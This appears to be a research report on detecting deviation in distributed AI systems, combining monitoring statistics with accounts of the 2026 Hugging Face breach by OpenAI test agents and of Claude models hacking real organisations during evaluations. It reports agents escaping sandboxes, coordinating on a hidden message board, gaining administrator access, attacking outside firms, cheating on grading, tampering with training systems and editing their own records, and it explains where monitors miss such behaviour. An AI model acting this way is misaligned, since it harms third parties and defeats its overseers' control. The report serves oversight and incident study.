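# Detecting misalignment early in distributed AI systems

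## What deviation means in a distributed AI system, and why it gives little signal

A distributed AI system runs as many copies or agents, or on many devices, so no single observer sees all of its behaviour by default. Much of the AI in everyday use is distributed. A company that offers a chatbot runs many copies of one model in several data centres. A bank, a hospital and a software firm may each rent the same model for different work, and phones carry small models that learn from what their owners type. Some distributed systems consist of agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as running code or filling in web forms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and plans again. A run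 is one pass through a task, from the first instruction to the last action.

When an AI system runs a million times a day for people in different companies, nobody can watch it work the way the person responsible for one program on one machine can. It may depart from its makers' intentions for weeks before anyone connects the signs.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers or users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the term more loosely for any gap between behaviour and intention. This covers both a model that advises someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash and a model that lies to advance a goal. The primer then separates ordinary errors, which are reliability failures, from strategic misbehaviour, where a model exploits a loophole, conceals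 information or breaks one instruction to satisfy another. Most of its strategic cases come from staged experiments, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The right remedy depends heavily on whether the behaviour is an error or a strategy, but an outside observer usually cannot tell at first, because only the behaviour is visible. This report therefore also uses the term deviation, which means observable behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended, whatever its cause. A software bug, a badly worded instruction, an attacker and a misaligned model can all produce the same unusual log entry, and detection has to start from that entry.

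### Copies, interacting agents and separate operators

Systems can be distributed in three ways, and each hides deviation differently. In the simplest, many copies of a model run under one operator, the organisation that runs the system and keeps its records. Any flaw in the model is then in every copy. Reid and colleagues point out that this produces correlated failures, unlike in a human workforce, where people tend to make separate mistakes. The operator holds all the records and can fix every copy with one repair, but the volume of records makes deviation hard to find.

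When agents interact, a deviation can also arise between agents that each follow their instructions. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which agents can affect what other agents do or know, through messages or a shared file. For example, one agent might forecast demand from past orders while another places orders 10% above the forecast as a safety margin. Neither has a fault, but the margin compounds, and after ten rounds the orders are 2.6 times what customers want. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found few that connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools in which a lead agent starts several workers. But agents that serve different employees already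 interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and nobody has thought to log these interactions.

The third arrangement is many operators who cannot see each other's records. Some share a platform with agreed rules, while others interact on the open internet without any. Either way, no organisation can inspect or stop another's agents, and the developer of the underlying model may be no better able to do so. Developers do not know how others use their model unless the company deploying it monitors that use and reports back, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A large system often combines all three arrangements, with identical copies working in teams at hundreds of firms.

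### Why deviation stays quiet

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took weeks to find a deviation that nobody was hiding. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error that began on 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Users complained, but the company could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback until late August, when it opened an investigation. Two more bugs appeared around that time. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the routing error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers deployed the fix on 4 September, thirty days after the routing error began.

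This case is mild because the cause was infrastructure and not the model's aims, but it shows most of the reasons deviation is hard to notice. At the start, more than 99% of requests went to the right servers. The error rate also differed between platforms. On Amazon's cloud service, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than four in a million, so customers there had practically nothing to notice. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably be sent back to it with the next. Some people therefore had a bad week while others saw normal service, and their reports contradicted each other. The other two bugs had different symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.

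Anthropic's evaluations, which ran throughout, missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a single slip left the final result intact. An agent's steps can also each pass inspection when the sequence as a whole would not. An agent repairing a report might read a configuration file, find a password in it, log in to a database and copy a table. Programmers do each of these things every day. Whether the sequence is a deviation depends on what the user authorised, and checking one action at a time can't determine this. Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, similarly argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that the unit to examine is the whole interaction, including its context, tool outputs and feedback, rather than a single question and answer.

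The instruments operators already have mostly don't measure deviation. Rao and colleagues distinguish between whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure and whether it continues to work as intended. Uptime, response speed and error counts measure the first. An agent that finishes its task by forbidden means responds quickly, returns no error and counts as a success. The IEEE Computer Society warns that a model can remain operational while it becomes progressively wrong. In the spring of 2026, for example, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that the company could immediately confirm that its programming interface and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. The complaints were still justified, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude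 Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated changes to the product built on top of those layers, each of which reached a different portion of traffic on its own schedule.

Operators commonly store a transcript of each agent run, which holds its messages, its actions and any recorded reasoning. The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought. A transcript may contain clear evidence of a deviation, but nobody is alerted until a monitor reads it. A monitor is any person, program or model that reviews behaviour and raises an alert. At one minute per transcript, reading a million runs a day would occupy more than 2,000 people full time. Rules may also prevent people from reading transcripts. Anthropic's privacy controls limited when its engineers could look at users' conversations, and in August 2025 this kept them from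 seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

### Looking for one fault in a million

Rarity alone can delay a warning. For example, if a system makes a million runs a day and a fault affects one run in a million at random, about one run a day goes wrong.

The monitor's coverage is the share of all runs it examines. Among those runs, its recall is the share of real deviations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Suppose coverage is 1%, recall is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If there are a million runs a day and one is faulty, the monitor examines 10,000 of them. It has a 1% chance of examining the faulty run and a 50% chance of flagging it if it does, so it produces one true flag every 200 days on average. It also produces about 10 false alarms a day, or 2,000 for each true flag.

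The detection delay is the time from the first deviation to the moment a responsible person recognises it. In this example, 200 days is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that a reviewer who has dismissed 2,000 alarms in a row will take the next one seriously. It is also an average, and there is about a 5% chance that no true flag arrives within 600 days. Changing the monitor's settings affects these numbers as follows.

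| Coverage | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average wait for a true flag | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 200 days | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 100 days | 10 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 2 days | 1,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.001% | 2 days | 10 |

Examining every run cuts the wait for a true flag to two days but leaves the ratio of false to true flags at 2,000 to one, because both increase in proportion. When runs are drawn at random, only a better monitor improves that ratio, and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 is hard for any monitor to achieve. It is easier to select which runs to examine. If a crude first filter could put half of all faulty runs into the 1% that the monitor examines, a true flag would come every four days. This works for faults with visible signs that someone can predict, such as the use of a password, but does little for others.

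If the same million runs are split evenly among 100 operators, each operator encounters the fault about once in 100 days. Even an operator that catches it every time then has a single odd event on record and nothing to compare it to, so it will reasonably treat the event as a one-off. After 100 days, the fault has occurred about 100 times across the system, but about 37 of the operators have not encountered it at all. An operator that relies on the 1% monitor can expect its first true flag after 20,000 days, or 55 years.

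### What a clean test record allows

Testing before release can miss rare faults even when every test passes. If a fault has probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*. By this result, known as the rule of three, *n* tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean record over 10,000 tests still allows a rate near 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that would be 300 daily failures. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million clean tests. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

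Real test sets are smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models receive billions of queries a day. The paper proposes measuring the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, rather than recording only a pass or a fail. This "elicitation probability" can be estimated by repeating the query many times or by reading the model's own output probabilities, and for many queries that look safe it is small but not zero. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set rise along a regular curve as the set grows, so they fitted the curve to the ten highest and extended it to far larger numbers of queries. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and for attempts to extract dangerous chemical or biological instructions, 86%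 of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is no estimate. But the method requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, and it assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did. When Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the single worst query would be, their estimates were too low 34% of the time. Monitoring after release still has to find deviations that nobody thought of, or that appear only in long tasks with real tools.

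### Noticing that a rate has changed

A fault in one run in a million is an extreme case. Monitors often flag a small share of runs continuously, and the important question is whether that share has increased. Xie recommends that operators of language models ask this as well as the usual question of whether a given answer is good. They would score every interaction, learn the normal pattern of scores, and raise an alarm when the scores persistently depart from it.

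The classic tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use in quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), describes it as a running total of evidence. Suppose 1% of runs at a site normally show some unwanted behaviour, and we want to detect a rise to 2%. The total starts at zero. Each run that shows the behaviour adds ln(2%/1%), or 0.693, because such a run is twice as likely if the rate has doubled. Each run that does not show it adds ln(98%/99%), or −0.0102. Whenever the total would drop below zero, it stays at zero, so that a long stretch without the behaviour cannot offset the evidence of a later rise.

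At the normal rate, the total loses about 0.0031 per run on average and stays near its floor. At the raised rate, it gains about 0.0039 per run. This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two conditions, which measures how much evidence one run supplies on average. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, so the average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the gain. For a threshold of ln(10,000), or about 9.21, the delay is about 2,350 runs. In that many runs, the raised rate of 2% produces about 47 cases, compared with about 24 at the normal rate of 1%.

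A lower threshold brings the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of ln(10,000), false alarms come at least 10,000 runs apart on average. Xie and colleagues simulate a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the test caught it after 60 observations, while a threshold of 1 would have led to a false alarm long before the shift. Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the spacing between false alarms, spacing them 100 million runs apart instead of 10,000 only doubles the delay. When false alarms have to be rare, no other test does appreciably better on average, provided the observations are independent and both rates are known.

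The delay is measured in observations, so its length in days depends on how fast observations arrive. One site that sees 100 runs a day needs about 24 days to notice that its rate has doubled. If 50 such sites pool their results and all of them shift together, the pool takes in 5,000 runs a day and the alarm comes after about half a day. The pool also takes in 10,000 runs every two days, so it may raise a false alarm that often, which is no more than the 50 sites would raise in total if each ran its own test. Raising the threshold until the pool has one false alarm in 100 days only increases the delay to about 16 hours.

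Pooling depends heavily on the condition that all sites shift together. If one site in 50 goes from 1% to 2%, the pooled rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%, and the total in a pooled test tuned to detect a doubling keeps drifting downwards, as it would with no change. The total begins to climb only when the pooled rate passes about 1.44%, which means that at least 23 of the 50 sites must have shifted. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2012) presents a procedure for this situation, in which a change affects an unknown subset of data streams and the unaffected ones contribute only noise. A simpler remedy is to run a separate test on each stream and watch the highest total. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compared this with adding up the totals from ten streams. Watching the highest total gave a quicker alarm when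 the change affected one or two streams, while adding up the totals was quicker when it affected three or more. An operator who does not know how far a deviation has spread therefore has good reason to do both.

Real monitors also take longer than the formula suggests because they do not observe the behaviour directly. If the monitor from the earlier example, with its 50% recall and 0.1% false-alarm rate, examines every run at the site with 100 runs a day, it flags about 0.6% of them before the change and 1.1% after. Each run then provides less than half as much evidence as direct observation would, so the delay grows from 24 days to about 55.

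*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured such a shortfall on a much smaller scale, within single answers. It tested how quickly detectors notice that a language model has begun to make things up, counting the delay in tokens (word fragments). The theoretical minimum was an average delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the missed cases included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, so a monitor's published detection delay means little without its recall, the share of cases it catches. Itkin traces most of the gap between the theoretical and measured delays to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

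A test for change needs a period of normal running to compare against. An agent that has deviated since its first day has no such period, so its misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline. The test also misses a deviation that stops before the total reaches the threshold. Innocent changes, however, do set off alarms. Xie lists new kinds of users, updated models and altered document collections among the things that shift behaviour after release. After an alarm, somebody therefore still has to read the transcripts to work out what happened.

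### What earlier warning costs

Earlier warning involves trade-offs in visibility, privacy and overhead. Visibility means who can see which part of the system's behaviour, and how soon. To widen it, someone has to give up control of records. A company that shares its agents' logs may reveal how its business works, or admit to a fault that its competitors have kept to themselves. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they did not know what to report to whom, or through which channel.

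Privacy limits what the people with access may read, because transcripts contain whatever users typed, including medical questions and trade secrets. Rao and colleagues cite research on two barriers to sharing activity logs. Operators cannot lawfully share logs containing personal data without consent, and promises to business customers also block sharing. The pooled CUSUM test does not need transcripts. Each of the 50 sites would have to send only the number of runs it examined and the number it flagged each day. The half-day alarm would therefore expose no conversations, but operators would not learn from it what the agents had been doing.

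Overhead is the computation, waiting time and human review that monitoring adds. A monitor that is itself a large model uses computation on every transcript it reads, and users have to wait if it must approve actions before they happen. Human review is probably the hardest part to expand. If every run is monitored and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the system with a million runs a day produces 1,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would keep 21 people busy full time, and those people would come across a real fault every second day.

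## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI staff saw signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach more than six weeks before it happened. The agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards that stop customers from using them to develop attacks.

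Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet. It could install software through an internal package store, which fetched packages from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, many agents used the same login for this store. Most of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

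OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let three researchers study what the agents had done, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test in July. The company intended them to be isolated from one another, which would have made this the simplest kind of distributed system, many copies under one operator. Instead, the agents interacted through the shared package store.

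### Notes between agents

The trouble began during training, when agents received tasks they could not complete. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task whose source files were on Google Drive, which it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a stray file behind. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. At 17:06 UTC it left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. By the next day other agents had found similar notes and were adding their own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board.

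No one at OpenAI appears to have noticed the first notes. This is understandable, since anyone who found one would have seen a short request for a missing file.

On 26 May agents first reached the open internet through the package store, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. This is the first time in OpenAI's account that a person noticed the behaviour. The company has not explained what the team made of it or whom it told. It says the team "observed" the activity and does not mention blocking it.

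The delay was more harmful than a delay in fixing a broken server because training continued. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. OpenAI found cases where agents earned scores by tampering with the systems around a task, and others where training reinforced improvised communication. The research model that later drove the breach was trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. By July, closing the routes it had used would no longer remove what it had learned.

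### An alert, an outage and a partial repair

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep inside the research network, in which a program was trying many connection points to see which were open. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store to post messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

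This decision is probably the most important in the case, and the people who made it had most of the relevant facts. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report includes no reasoning by employees. One plausible guess is that a port sweep during a test of hacking ability looked to them like an agent doing what it was told.

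The agents kept working for another week, until their traffic made the package store unavailable late on 4 July. Uptime is usually a poor guide to deviation, so it was lucky that an ordinary outage exposed it here. On 5 July, responders restoring the service found altered settings and an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared login from new work, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and had a rebuilt store running at 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild also unintentionally wiped the message board. ExploitGym and the other security tests resumed on 7 July.

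This repair addressed the break-in but not the communication between agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why contact between agents mattered. Yet a team had seen the board in late May, and on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the leaders opened their incident.

Less than twelve hours after the rebuilt store came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Another attempt succeeded through a previously unknown flaw at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild. Agents were exchanging messages again that afternoon.

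### The breach, as two companies saw it

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Agents began trying to access private datasets, and METR found that Hugging Face's systems blocked some of them as bots because the requests came from an OpenAI server. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a production server. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. By Monday they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

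Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which language models sort through security records to separate real signals from daily noise. A combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The company shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, about two days after they first took data. It also promised that a severe signal would in future page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen that weekend.

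To work out what had happened, Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender pasting in attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so no credentials or attack data left the company. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose agents they were or which model they ran. It reported the matter to law enforcement.

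OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had touched its data.

By this time agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face breach. At 12:03 on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package store's accounts. Responders traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. Nobody yet suspected a connection to Hugging Face.

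OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they wrote to ask Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but could not see the damage, while Hugging Face could study the damage in detail without knowing who had caused it. Either company could have made the link some days earlier if it had seen the other's records.

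Finding every copy of the model took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version, which had been receiving little traffic.

### How long the delays were

The table shows the number of calendar days from each signal to 11 July, when the agents first took data from Hugging Face, and to 20 July, when OpenAI understood that its agents had done it.

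| Signal | Who saw it at the time | Days to the breach | Days to OpenAI's recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | Nobody, as far as is known | 60 | 69 |
| Message board and disallowed internet access, 26 May | An internal team | 46 | 55 |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | On-call responders | 14 | 23 |
| Compromised package store, 5 July | Responders and their leaders | 6 | 15 |
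| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 0 | 9 |
| Public disclosure, 16 July | Anyone | 5 days after | 4 |
| Alert about the store's accounts, 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | 8 days after | 1 |

The detection delay for this incident depends on which deviation is measured, so a company could truthfully report only the shortest delay and appear very quick. The delay was nine days for the attack on an outside company. For unauthorised communication between agents, it was two weeks before an employee saw it and 69 days before the company as a whole understood what it had led to. For the misuse of the package store as a stepping stone, staff understood the essentials on 27 June, within about a day of the agents becoming administrators.

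The definition in the previous section counts the time until a *responsible* person recognises the deviation, and most of the difference depends on who counts as responsible. The staff on call on 27 June recognised the deviation, but either they lacked the authority to treat it as more than a security nuisance, or they had the authority and did not think that was needed.

### What the reconstruction took

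METR's figures indicate how much activity went unnoticed. From the evening of 8 July to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day.

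Nearly all of these agents changed their behavior together, within hours. A test for change that pools data across agents works best in that situation. Nobody was keeping a simple hourly count of how many agents were contacting Hugging Face, which would have shown a jump.

Reconstructing the attack was slow. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, it ran a broader search for any run that had touched the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The transcripts recorded when each run began and ended but not when each action took place. OpenAI said it could not restore those times within the limits it had, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against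 20 exact times the company retrieved.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty working years to read. The previous section's estimate of one minute per transcript does not apply to agents that run for days.

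The investigators therefore had AI analysts do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI supplied free, or about $300 per transcript. This gave them an understanding of the attack that no human team could have reached in six days, but METR describes the AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

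The analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts by METR's estimate. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The records were also incomplete, and the investigators believe they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

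Despite these gaps, the investigation changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone there to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that most agents on the board could already produce a correct flag by cheating. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, so a monitor watching for suspiciously good results would not have detected it.

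### Signs in the training records

After the incident, OpenAI used language models to search millions of stored runs for earlier traces of the same behaviour. Anthropic then did the same with its own logs. OpenAI looked closely at training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that several things had been changing in them for weeks.

One signal was how often agents probed their surroundings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. The rate of this probing rose over the course of training. The cumulative-sum test can in principle catch such a rise easily, but someone has to decide what counts as probing. OpenAI concedes that this is hard, because developers often want an agent to find clever shortcuts. The rising rate could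 therefore have been mistaken for improving skill.

Unauthorised communication is the more instructive case because its overall rate stayed roughly flat while the rate of serious instances, such as agents passing each other data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Suppose that 1,000 runs a week include ten with unauthorised messages, and that one of the ten is serious in the first week and six are some weeks later. A test for change in the weekly total would not raise an alarm, because the total is still ten. The same test applied only to serious cases, and tuned to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% of runs, would raise an alarm after about 1,600 runs, or eleven days, at the threshold of 9.21 used earlier.

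These figures are invented, but any operator that counts incidents without grading them by severity can miss the change that matters. Grading is difficult too, because somebody has to write the scale in advance. OpenAI defined a serious message after it had seen what such messages led to. In May, anyone grading one agent's request to another for a missing file might well have given it the lowest rating.

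The third sign was that the tasks agents discussed on the message board were mostly ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Detecting this required no judgement about the agents' behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. The pattern fits the first incidents in May, when agents also looked for outside help because their tasks could not be done.

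OpenAI could have drawn up the list of unsolved tasks before July from its own test results. If runs were spread evenly across tasks, a monitor restricted to the unsolved ones would have read roughly a fifth of the material and covered most of the tasks behind the board. A crude first filter like this shortens the wait for a true flag without a better monitor. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board, so the reasoning allowance could serve as a second filter. Both filters help narrow the search, but neither proves anything about a single run, because most agents with hopeless tasks did not attack anyone.

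### Were the signals missing, or did nobody connect them?

OpenAI may have learned of the breach so late because its monitoring did not produce the signals that would have revealed it, or because the people who received those signals never put them together. The first problem calls for more monitoring, which would do little to fix the second.

For the period from 8 to 19 July, missing signals are the better explanation. Agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the first alert that OpenAI reports. OpenAI was already running chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that it did not run them on these evaluations. The unmonitored transcripts contained plenty of warning signs. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another called the hacking on the board "clearly unethical"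 and declined to join. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees wrote to executives about weak security around the models months before the breach. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

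The evidence from before 7 July, by contrast, suggests that warning signals existed. One team saw the message board in May and another group identified it in June, but the leaders who approved the repair in July had not heard of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reads the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI comes close to agreeing. Its technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the summary it published on the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

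On 27 June, the responders did connect the port sweep, the test, the message board and the route into the network, but they still let the run continue. They lacked a reason to see the combination as serious. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the breach "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the work of models that resort to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

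A security team treats a compromised server as a vulnerability and considers the incident over once it is fixed. But if the cause is a model that has learned to look for vulnerabilities whenever it gets stuck, fixing one achieves little, and the agents are likely to find another soon, as they did within 47 hours. The July repair was competent security work, but it addressed the wrong problem. OpenAI's planned remedies suggest that it has reached a similar view. Alongside wider monitoring, it is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may stop a run or approve its restart.

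The warning signs are easier to see now than they were in June, because the published timelines list the signals that turned out to matter and omit similar ones that came to nothing. A test that asks thousands of agents to attack software must set off many alerts. Letting the run continue after the port sweep was a bad mistake if there were only three such sweeps that month, but it looks more reasonable if there were three hundred, since stopping each time would have made the test impossible. Without that number, no one can calculate the false-alarm rate of a stricter policy. OpenAI's claim for its current monitor has a related weakness, because the company improved the monitor's recall using what it learned from this incident.

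METR's investigation cannot settle these questions. OpenAI limited its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its response. The one transcript METR saw from before the rebuild, from the agent thought to have been the first to gain administrator rights, shows a message board already in use on 26 June. Public knowledge of what employees saw in May, June and early July, and of why they acted as they did, comes from OpenAI's account and the recollections of two unnamed employees.

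## Incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI found by searching old logs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It found suspicious transcripts the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest happened in April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

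### The first search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 security test runs in which the company thought a model could have got online. In each incident, Claude was attempting an exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. It had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

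In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company whose web address used the same name. It broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these systems, a security firm's scanner, leaked credentials that Claude used to get into more of that firm's infrastructure.

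Anthropic received no alert, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. PyPI's security system removed the package automatically, but no one could tell from the removal that the uploader was an AI model taking a test.

Anthropic was already monitoring its staff's use of coding agents, but it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this monitoring left out evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample could easily miss all six runs. A 1% sample has a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has only a 47% chance.

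Even a reviewer who drew one of the six might not have recognised the problem, because everyone involved thought the machines were offline. The reviewer could easily have read about a malicious upload to PyPI and concluded, as Claude did in its chain of thought, that the exercise included a realistic copy of PyPI.

### A fourth incident and a search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used AI agents for its first search of the records. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, staff found a set of runs that the search had missed and that also had internet access. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The incident had been in the records for six to eight months.

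As far as anyone knows, the first search found every serious incident in the transcripts it examined, but it did not examine every transcript that mattered. This kind of error is hard to notice because a search can't flag transcripts it doesn't examine. Anthropic caught it only because people had to put the records together for another purpose.

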